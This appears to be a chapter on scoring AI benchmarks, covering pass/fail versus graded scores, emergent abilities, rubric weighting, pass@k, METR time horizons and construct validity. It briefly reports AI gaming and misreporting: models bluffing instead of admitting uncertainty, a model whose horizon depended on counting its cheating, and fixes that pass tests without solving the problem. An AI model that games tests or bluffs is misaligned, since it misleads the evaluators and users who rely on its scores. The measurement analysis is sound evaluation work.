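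Converting a graded score to pass/fail also discards information. The psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated how much in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). If a researcher splits a normally distributed score at its mean, its correlation with another measure falls to about 80% of its original value, so a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40. The share of variance it explains falls by about 36%, and statistical power falls about as much as if the researcher had discarded more than a third of the sample. The loss is larger when the cut is farther from the mean. If only a tenth of the scores pass, the share of variance explained falls by about two-thirds.

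This assumes that the graded score is a finer measure of the same thing, which is doubtful for the review of the made-up data. Noticing minor flaws is a different ability from noticing fraud, so the evaluator loses little by ignoring the first.

To compare two models, an evaluator needs the difference between their scores to be large relative to the standard error of that difference. Low variance alone isn't enough. A grader that gave every attempt 0.5 would have no variance, but its scores couldn't distinguish a better model from a worse one.

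By this standard, partial credit may not help at all. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points on the binary score, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the results are independent. Its lead on the partial score is 5.3 points. Because some tasks earned full marks and others much less, the partial scores must have a certain amount of spread, and even with the smallest possible spread, this lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

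The limit on variance doesn't guarantee an advantage here because the two scores have different means. A binary score varies most when the pass rate is 50%, and these models pass only 13% and 21% of the tasks. Their partial scores average close to 50%, where scores can vary much more.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The choice between pass/fail and graded scores became central to a dispute about whether models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. On one arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If abilities appear this way, developers can't predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, and a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

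Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often caused the apparent jumps. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. Under *exact match*, a pass/fail rule that requires every token to be right, its expected score is q³⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 30 tokens |
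|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Accuracy per token rises by only nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, while the exact-match score rises from 4% to 74%. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many changes it would take to correct them, and the sudden improvements became gradual. With more test questions, they could also see that smaller models did better than chance under exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and a form of multiple-choice grading. They also produced sudden jumps in image models' scores by choosing an all-or-nothing measure.

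Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact match might hide gradual improvement. In a 2023 blog post, Wei replied that people care about exact match in arithmetic because an answer with most of its digits right is still wrong. His point is compatible with the claim that a smoother measure could reveal progress earlier, but it means that the jump matters to users even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

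A smooth measure also doesn't make the pass rate easy to predict. A forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per token when the true figure is 99% will predict an exact-match score of 55% instead of 74%. The formula holds only if errors are independent, and they often aren't. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 has a partial score of 54.8%. If it had that chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints independently, it would finish about one task in ten million. It finishes one in five because its successes are concentrated in certain tasks.

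Pass/fail results can be predictable if the evaluator runs enough attempts. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. Measuring very low pass rates in small models takes many attempts at each problem, but a simple test suite can still grade them.

Later work also suggested that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the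 model's confidence in the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer but still choose a wrong one if its confidence in that option grows even faster.

The dispute therefore has no single answer for all abilities. A sudden rise in a pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model unless a suitable graded score also jumps. But a graded score that rises smoothly doesn't show when the model will start finishing tasks.

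Developers often compare two sets of training data by training small models on each, then use the better set for a large model. For this they need benchmarks that rank the two sets the same way at both scales. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's *signal* as how widely it spreads models' scores, and its *noise* as how much one model's score fluctuates between versions saved near the end of training. Among the 30 benchmarks it examined, those with more signal relative to noise better predicted which choice would work at large scale.

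Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of how well the model predicts the text of a correct answer often improved this ratio. Removing noisy groups of questions could also help, even though it made the benchmark smaller. But both changes can affect what the benchmark measures. A model may predict a correct proof or program well without being able to write one, and the removed questions may have tested part of the ability. A developer who is only choosing between two sets of training data can accept that, but a buyer who needs finished programs still has to test whether the model can write them.

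## Ways to build a graded measure

Evaluators can get a finer scale than pass/fail by giving partial credit within a task, or by combining pass/fail results from many attempts and tasks. Both methods require choosing a formula, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same models differently.

### Shares of tests and milestones

The simplest graded score is the share of tests or milestones that an attempt passes. If some matter more than others, the evaluator can use a weighted average, as in *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which grades office tasks in several languages.

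A share of tests can give credit for work the agent didn't do. Suppose eight of the software company's twelve tests check features that the planted bug didn't affect. An agent that does nothing passes all eight and scores 67%. An attempt that passes nine tests scores 75%, although it has fixed only one of the four things that were broken. The company can correct for this with s₀, the score of the untouched program:

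corrected score = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The attempt that passes nine tests now scores (9 − 8) / (12 − 8), or 25%. An attempt that fixes nothing and breaks one working feature scores −25%.

Overlapping tests distort the score in another way. If three of the four remaining tests call the same function, a mistake in that function lowers the score by 75 points, while a mistake anywhere else lowers it by 25. The company could treat the three tests as one check, so that the score is based on requirements met instead of tests passed.

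### Scores between a starting and a reference solution

Some tasks have no point at which the work is complete, because a solution can always be better. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, was built for such work. The agent gets a poor but working solution to improve, and METR compares the result with a reference solution by an expert:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

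Suppose the company asks for a faster report generator. The program takes 60 seconds at the start and 20 seconds after an engineer improves it. An agent that gets it down to 30 seconds scores (60 − 30) / (60 − 20), or 75%, and one that beats the engineer scores more than 100%.

The score depends on how good the reference is. If a second engineer gets the program down to 15 seconds, the agent's time of 30 seconds scores only 67%. The score also depends on the unit. In seconds, cutting the time from 60 to 40 counts the same as cutting it from 40 to 20, although the first cut makes the program 50% faster and the second doubles its speed. On a logarithmic scale, the two cuts count for 37 and 63 points. These choices matter most when the evaluator averages several tasks, because a task with a weak reference can produce scores far above 100% and dominate the average.

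In 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts on RE-Bench when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight hours. Models have since caught up. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in 86% to 100% of its attempts on four of the tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least some attempts (METR, 2026).

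### Weighted rubrics

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, grade long research reports on 101 questions, using 2,593 criteria that people wrote. The scoring works as in HealthBench, except that the LLM judge can also give half marks. With a weight w between −5 and 5 and a mark m of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion,

score = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

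Suppose the software company grades the model's notes to users with these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains what caused the fault | 5 |
| Says what changed | 3 |
| Mentions any remaining limits | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Makes a false claim | −5 |

A note that meets all four positive criteria but makes a false claim scores 7/12 (58%), the same as an accurate note that never explains the cause. If the company lowers the weight for explaining the cause from 5 to 4, the first note scores 6/11 (55%) and the second scores 7/11 (64%), so a one-point change in one weight puts the accurate note nine percentage points ahead.

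The equal scores show the usual weakness of a weighted sum, that strengths can make up for any fault. Sharma and colleagues call criteria with weights of 4 or 5 mandatory, but their formula treats these like all the others. They point out that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or only a lack of polish.

### Critical criteria

A hybrid score prevents strengths from making up for a serious fault. The evaluator marks some criteria as critical and gives partial credit for the rest only if the attempt passes every critical one:

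score = weighted average of the other criteria, if every critical criterion passes; otherwise 0

The company could make it critical that the note contains no false claims. The first note would then score 0, and the second 58%.

In EmailBench, Singh and colleagues pass an attempt if it meets every critical requirement and its combined score from the fixed checks and the judge is at least 0.5. This pass mark is low enough that, on a task where none of the fixed checks is critical, an agent could fail all of them, get full marks from the judge and still pass (½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5). LLM judges are often lenient towards wrong answers, so it is safer to mark a fixed check as critical wherever a task has one.

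The fixed check also has to test what matters. In an example from Singh and colleagues, checking that a folder exists doesn't show that the agent moved the right messages into it. A grading error on any critical criterion can reduce a good attempt's score to zero, so the list of critical criteria should be short.

### Two grades or three

With a rubric, the evaluator also has to decide how finely to mark each criterion. Sharma and colleagues compared three LLM judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports. With three grades, the macro-F1 between judges and people was 0.53 to 0.57. When they merged "partly satisfied" with "not satisfied", it rose to 0.72 to 0.76. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

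Part of that difference comes from the statistic. If all grades are equally common, random marking gets a macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Relative to those baselines, the judges got about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement with two grades and a third of the way with three. So the middle grade is probably harder to apply, but the difference in raw scores overstates how much harder.

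The claim about distinguishing reports also has some support. The three research systems ranked in the same order under both schemes, and the gaps between them were slightly wider with two grades. But three systems are too few to show that this holds generally.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends keeping at least three grades. Cole focuses mainly on judges whose marks serve as rewards in training, where a developer needs to notice if the model's work is changing in unwanted ways. Cole treats each pass/fail mark as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. If all the scores move away from the cutoff in proportion to their distance from it, none crosses it, so no mark changes.

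For example, suppose the unreported scores for one criterion follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff for a pass is 1. About 16% of answers pass. Stretching the scores away from the cutoff by a factor of 1.5 lowers the mean to −0.5 and raises the standard deviation to 1.5. About 16% still pass, although the failed answers are now much worse. If the judge also gives half marks for scores between 0 and 1, the change shows up as a drop in the share of answers with half marks, from 34% to 21%.

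Cole proves that adding a third grade reveals every change of this kind if the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. Cole also constructed 14 such stretches from a judge's marks on seven criteria for two sets of mathematics and science problems. All 14 were visible with three grades, though none changed the pass/fail results. With 1,024 answers and a stretch of 1.5, a statistical test given both distributions would have detected each one at least 96.5% of the time.

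This shows only what adding a third grade can reveal in principle, because Cole constructed the changes, did not compare the judge with people, and found that the underlying model didn't fit HealthBench. Even a continuous score can't distinguish real improvement from a change, such as a more confident style, that raises the judge's score on every criterion in the same pattern that improvement would. In one constructed case, two models had identical tables of three-level marks even though their implied accuracy differed by 18 points.

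The two findings are compatible because Sharma and colleagues measured whether a judge gives a particular criterion the same mark as a person would, while Cole asks whether the marks for a thousand answers together reveal a change. If a judge confuses "partly" and "not" at random, many individual marks will be wrong, but the share of "partly" marks can still show that the failures are getting worse.

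That works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error throughout. If it gives half marks more generously because a new model writes more fluently, the middle grade will show a change that hasn't happened. Cole's proof assumes fixed cutoffs, but in the mathematics experiment the cutoffs appeared to drift by more than chance would explain.

An evaluator can record three grades and use only two for the headline score, since splitting merged grades later would require grading again. The evaluator should check agreement with human graders separately for each cutoff. Defining the middle grade more clearly may also help. Sharma and colleagues raised agreement by one to four points by adding short examples to the criteria. When they had a language model expand the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points.

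### Efficiency relative to people

Two agents can both finish a task while one wastes far more effort. ARC-AGI-3's scores reflect this difference. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent finishes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

*VISTA* (2026) attributes this version to the official scoring software. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%.

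In ARC Prize's examples, an agent that matches the baseline scores 100%, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Without the square, the second agent would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for inefficient play. The cap keeps a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Unfinished levels score zero.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Early levels get low weights because they serve as tutorials and an agent can sometimes finish them by accident. In one game, random actions solve the first level about once in 355 attempts. An agent that matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. With equal weights, it would score 60%.

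ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline on each level used to be the second-best person, and an agent could score at most 100% on a level. The baseline is now the median person, and the cap is 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline sometimes rewarded luck, because an early choice could rule out the shortest route and the player had no way of knowing it. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100% overall, even after beating it easily on every other level.

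Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 20 actions and the median person in 30. An agent that takes 40 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. ARC Prize reports that scores rose by only about half a percentage point overall. But the best model at the time scored 0.5%, so there was little to rescale, and the same change could have raised a stronger model's score much more.

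The median baseline excludes people who never finish a level, so it is less typical than the word "median" suggests. In one of the public games, only two of twelve players finished the last level, which carries the most weight. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players, so the baseline for that level comes from one person.

ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means an agent was at least as efficient as the baseline on every level, but this has not been strictly true since April. In a five-level game, an agent that reaches the 115% cap on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last and hardest level to score 100% overall. It can get that 70% while taking about 20% more actions than the baseline.

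ARC Prize's formula also ignores all effort outside the game, including reasoning and tool calls, so an agent that spends hours planning each move can get the same score as one that finds the answer immediately. That suits a test of how much a player learns from each action, but a buyer would also have to consider cost.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Pass/fail scoring gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so a model that always guesses can only gain by it. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages developers to produce models that bluff. They proposed that evaluators state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and score answers like this:

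- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is c − 3(1 − c). At c = 0.8 this is 0.2, so the model should answer. At c = 0.6 it is −0.6, so the model should respond "I don't know". The two options have the same expected score at c = 0.75.

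The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another declines 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right. The first leads by 70 to 57 on plain accuracy. With the penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 and the second scores 57 − 3 × 3 = 48.

Which ranking is better depends on the construct. The penalised score combines a model's knowledge with its ability to detect its own errors. That is useful for a customer who will act on the answers, but in a test of knowledge alone, the second ability adds construct-irrelevant variance. The threshold should reflect how much harm an error would do, and the prompt has to state it. Otherwise, a model that answers at 60% confidence will lose points for breaking a rule that was not in the prompt.

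Penalties also increase the effect of grading errors. With t = 0.75, a false fail turns a score of 1 into −3, a drop four times as large as under pass/fail scoring. An evaluator using one of the rule-based checkers that reject 14% of right answers would have to fix the checker before adding penalties.

### Repeated runs

An evaluator can also get a graded score for a task by running it several times and reporting the share of attempts that pass. Two other measures use the same runs. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

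pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

At p = 60% and k = 5, pass@k is 99% and pass^k is 8%.

Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate programs written by OpenAI's Codex models, and τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how consistently an agent serves customers. Pass@k is useful when someone can identify a successful attempt and discard the rest, for example by running a test suite. Without such a check, a user with five answers can't tell which one to use. Pass@k also rewards guessing, since a model that picks at random from four options has a pass@5 of 76%.

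The evaluator has to calculate either measure for each task and average the results. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate instead can give a very different answer, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the last group, its overall success rate is 50%. Applying the formulas to that rate gives a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while averaging over the tasks gives 66% and 34%.

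With only a few runs per task, putting the observed success rate into the formulas also introduces a bias. On average, it makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimates count the possible groups of k attempts instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in ten attempts, there are 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 6 of them, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%. Both succeeded in 15, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%.

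Readers should check what these labels mean in each paper. Pass@1 is normally the average success rate of a single attempt. Li and colleagues use "Pass@1" for the average partial-credit score from the best of up to three complete runs, so their figure is neither a pass rate nor the score of a typical run. If run averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three will on average be about 2.5 points above a typical run.

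### METR's ladder of tasks

Another way to get a graded measure from pass/fail results is to order tasks by difficulty and see how hard they can get before a model fails. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) began with 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects that take many hours.

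Researchers first timed people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful completion times as each task's length. They estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

The method needs pass/fail results, so Kwa and colleagues converted the graded scores to pass or fail. For most of the graded tasks, a pass meant reaching the target score given to the people in the study. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Many skilled people also fail by that standard, roughly half of them if the scores are spread evenly around the average.

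Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The general formula for the horizon at a success rate p is

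horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In this example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The ladder's main advantage is its range. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. On almost any single benchmark, GPT-2 would have scored at the floor or o3 at the ceiling. Converting scores to pass/fail seems to have distorted the main trend little, since o3 was still above it when Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores.

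The hours in a two-hour horizon measure human work, and a model usually takes much less time. People often misread the result to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The horizon applies to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. One of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### The top of the ladder

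The ladder works best when a model passes some long tasks and fails others. Once it passes nearly all of them, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the set, so the horizon is an extrapolation from the curve. The table shows the horizon that a curve with β = 1 implies for different success rates on eight-hour tasks.

| Success on 8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
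| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |
| 90% | 72 hours |
| 95% | 152 hours |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% more than doubles the horizon, and METR has little data to measure such small differences. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for only 5 of those. It now labels any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The suite reveals little about a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

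A few tasks can also have a large effect. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but only about seven when METR left out the public tasks. The model had done very well on RE-Bench, all of which is public, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on those topics, even inadvertently.

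The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, so the top models' horizons are probably too high as well. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

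The shape of the curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

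METR tried about a dozen other curves and methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks and often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

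### Equal steps and chosen weights

Under any of these formulas, a rise from 40% to 50% may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. METR asks task writers for scores that correspond to difficulty, but the writers can rarely check whether the steps are equal, because nobody can directly observe the ability being measured.

This matters even to an evaluator who only wants to rank models. Suppose one agent matches people on the first of two equally weighted levels and takes five times as many actions as they do on the second, so its efficiencies are 100% and 20%. Another agent has an efficiency of 65% on both. The second agent leads 65% to 60% on average efficiency. If the evaluator squares the efficiencies before averaging, as in ARC-AGI-3, the first agent leads 52% to 42%. Squaring never changes which agent did better on a single level, but it changes how much a high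 score on one level can make up for a low score on another.

Time horizons have the advantage of using a unit, human working time, that exists outside the test. An evaluator can say that 16 hours is twice as much human work as eight without knowing whether the second eight hours take as much additional ability as the first. But a task's length depends on who is timed. On a set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor an hour could therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

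The reference point can also be chosen mostly for convenience. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a version of the ARC-AGI-3 formula to a set of mazes and uses 70% of the maximum number of steps as the reference, which it describes as pragmatic, not as a calibrated human baseline. Using 80% instead would raise every score below the cap by up to 31%.

Weights are judgements about what matters, so the people who will use the result should help set them. The software company could ask two of its support staff to weight the criteria for the notes independently, then calculate every model's score with each set of weights. If the same model leads both times, the exact weights don't matter much. If the order changes, the company would do better to report separate scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity. For their office tasks, Li and colleagues also report the rubric score,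 the share of software tests passed and the LLM judge's rating separately.

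## Checking scores against evidence from outside the test

Even with good tasks and no grading errors, an evaluator can be wrong about what the scores mean. To check their interpretation, they have to compare the scores with evidence from outside the test, such as results on another test of the same ability or performance on the real work the test stands in for.

### Two abilities, two methods

Every score reflects both an ability and a method of measuring it. Two multiple-choice tests may rank models in the same order because they measure the same ability, or because some models are better at multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, separated these explanations by measuring at least two abilities, each with at least two methods, and comparing the scores.

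Suppose the software company wants to know whether finding faults and fixing them are separate abilities. In its multiple-choice tests, a model picks the faulty line or the right fix from a list. In its open tests, the model has to name the line or write the fix itself. The company gives all four tests to a large group of models and calculates the correlations. These invented figures would be a good result:

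| | Finding, choice | Fixing, choice | Finding, open | Fixing, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Fixing, choice | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
| Finding, open | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
| Fixing, open | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each test with a repeat of itself. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.70 are convergent evidence, because they compare different methods of testing the same ability. The discriminant evidence is that both are higher than the correlations between tests of different abilities, which are 0.50 and 0.45 when the tests share a method and 0.25 and 0.30 when they don't. Sharing a method seems to add about 0.2 to a correlation.

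If the 0.65 and 0.70 had been 0.30, and the tests with the same format had correlated at 0.80, the scores would mostly reflect the format. If all six correlations had been about 0.70, the methods would agree, but the company would have no evidence that finding and fixing are separate abilities. With three or more abilities, Campbell and Fiske also check whether the abilities relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method.

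They found that real data often failed these checks. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have rated classmates they liked highly on everything. An evaluator who asks one LLM judge to rate notes for both accuracy and clarity could get the same effect, and would need a second method, such as fact-checking the notes, to detect it.

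High correlations can also count against a test. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of mental alertness. Both had parts based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The parts of the social intelligence test had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other, but 0.33 with the parts of the mental alertness test that used a different method. Campbell and Fiske concluded that these results completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate ability.

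Psychologists later tried to estimate the effects of ability and method with statistical models. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models can fail to reach a solution, and researchers don't agree on how to specify them. For a small set of tests, the company can learn a lot from the table alone.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for language models because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores may reflect some general quality instead of mathematical ability.

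Positive correlations aren't a fault in themselves. The theory of human abilities that Freiesleben uses includes a general factor, so it predicts them. But it also predicts that some abilities are more closely related than others.

A common cause can hide that structure. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate 0.7 with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Removing the effect of size doesn't fully solve the problem, because larger models may really be better at both abilities.

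In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from capabilities. The data were public leaderboard scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. All 171 correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, with an average of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the performance that size predicted, the average was still 0.48.

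Kearns's *structured capabilities model* has two parts:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + a part that size doesn't explain

adjusted score on a task = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to that task

A *loading* is how strongly a task depends on a capability. The adjustment accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as size increases. The model estimates five capabilities from the scores, and Kearns then interprets each one by looking at which tasks load on it.

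The thesis compares this with two simpler approaches. A standard factor model, which psychologists use for human tests, includes the second equation but not size. Observational scaling laws, from computer science, compress the scores into a few components that capture as much of the variation as possible. These scaling laws have no separate error for each task, so a quirk in how one task is worded can affect the estimate of a capability.

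In the standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was related to LLM size. In the structured model, which includes size explicitly, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes from this that the single dominant factor was an illusion and had been a proxy for size.

The results don't support the second part of that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a factor model that used the adjusted scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because the scores were adjusted, not because the model included size. The structured model's three main factors also remained related to size.

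Adding size made the model slightly worse on one common measure of misfit (0.068 against 0.062, where lower is better) but better on two measures that balance fit against complexity. The improvement shows that size helps explain the scores, which researchers already knew, but it is weaker evidence that the factors are real capabilities.

Kearns then tested prediction. For each task, the structured model estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the weakest 80% of results to learn how those capabilities related to the remaining task, and predicted the strongest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. But the improvement over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, and if the two methods were equally good,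 it would do at least that well 18% of the time by chance. A single task, about the order of events, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

The sample of 4,395 models is also less informative than its size suggests, because many models on such leaderboards are variants of each other. Kearns cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard project and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Because all 19 tasks were multiple choice, we can't tell from the data how much of the correlation comes from the format. Campbell and Fiske's approach would require testing the same abilities with open answers too.

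Further training could help to separate a capability from model size. If a developer trains a model further on mathematics, and its scores rise on several kinds of mathematics test but not on history tests, size can't explain the rise, because the model is the same size as before.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Two benchmarks can give similar results and both be poor measures of real work. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as successful if it passes the tests, but a fix gets into an open-source project only if the maintainers, the programmers who run the project, are willing to merge it into their code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often these two standards give the same result.

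METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 fixes by AI models for 95 of the 500 tasks. The fixes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each fix or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

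The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers can disagree about style, and standards may have changed since the fixes were written, so METR used 68% as the baseline for an acceptable fix. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

The models' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their automated test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' fixes passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, or 33% after the adjustment.

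METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 human fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human fixes and judged them more generously, which would make the gap look too large. But even a 16-point gap is substantial.

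Some rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. To check whether maintainers were being fussy, METR also counted a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores.

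The gap also affects time horizons. METR estimated a 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes using the automated tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the difference shows how much a horizon can depend on what counts as success.

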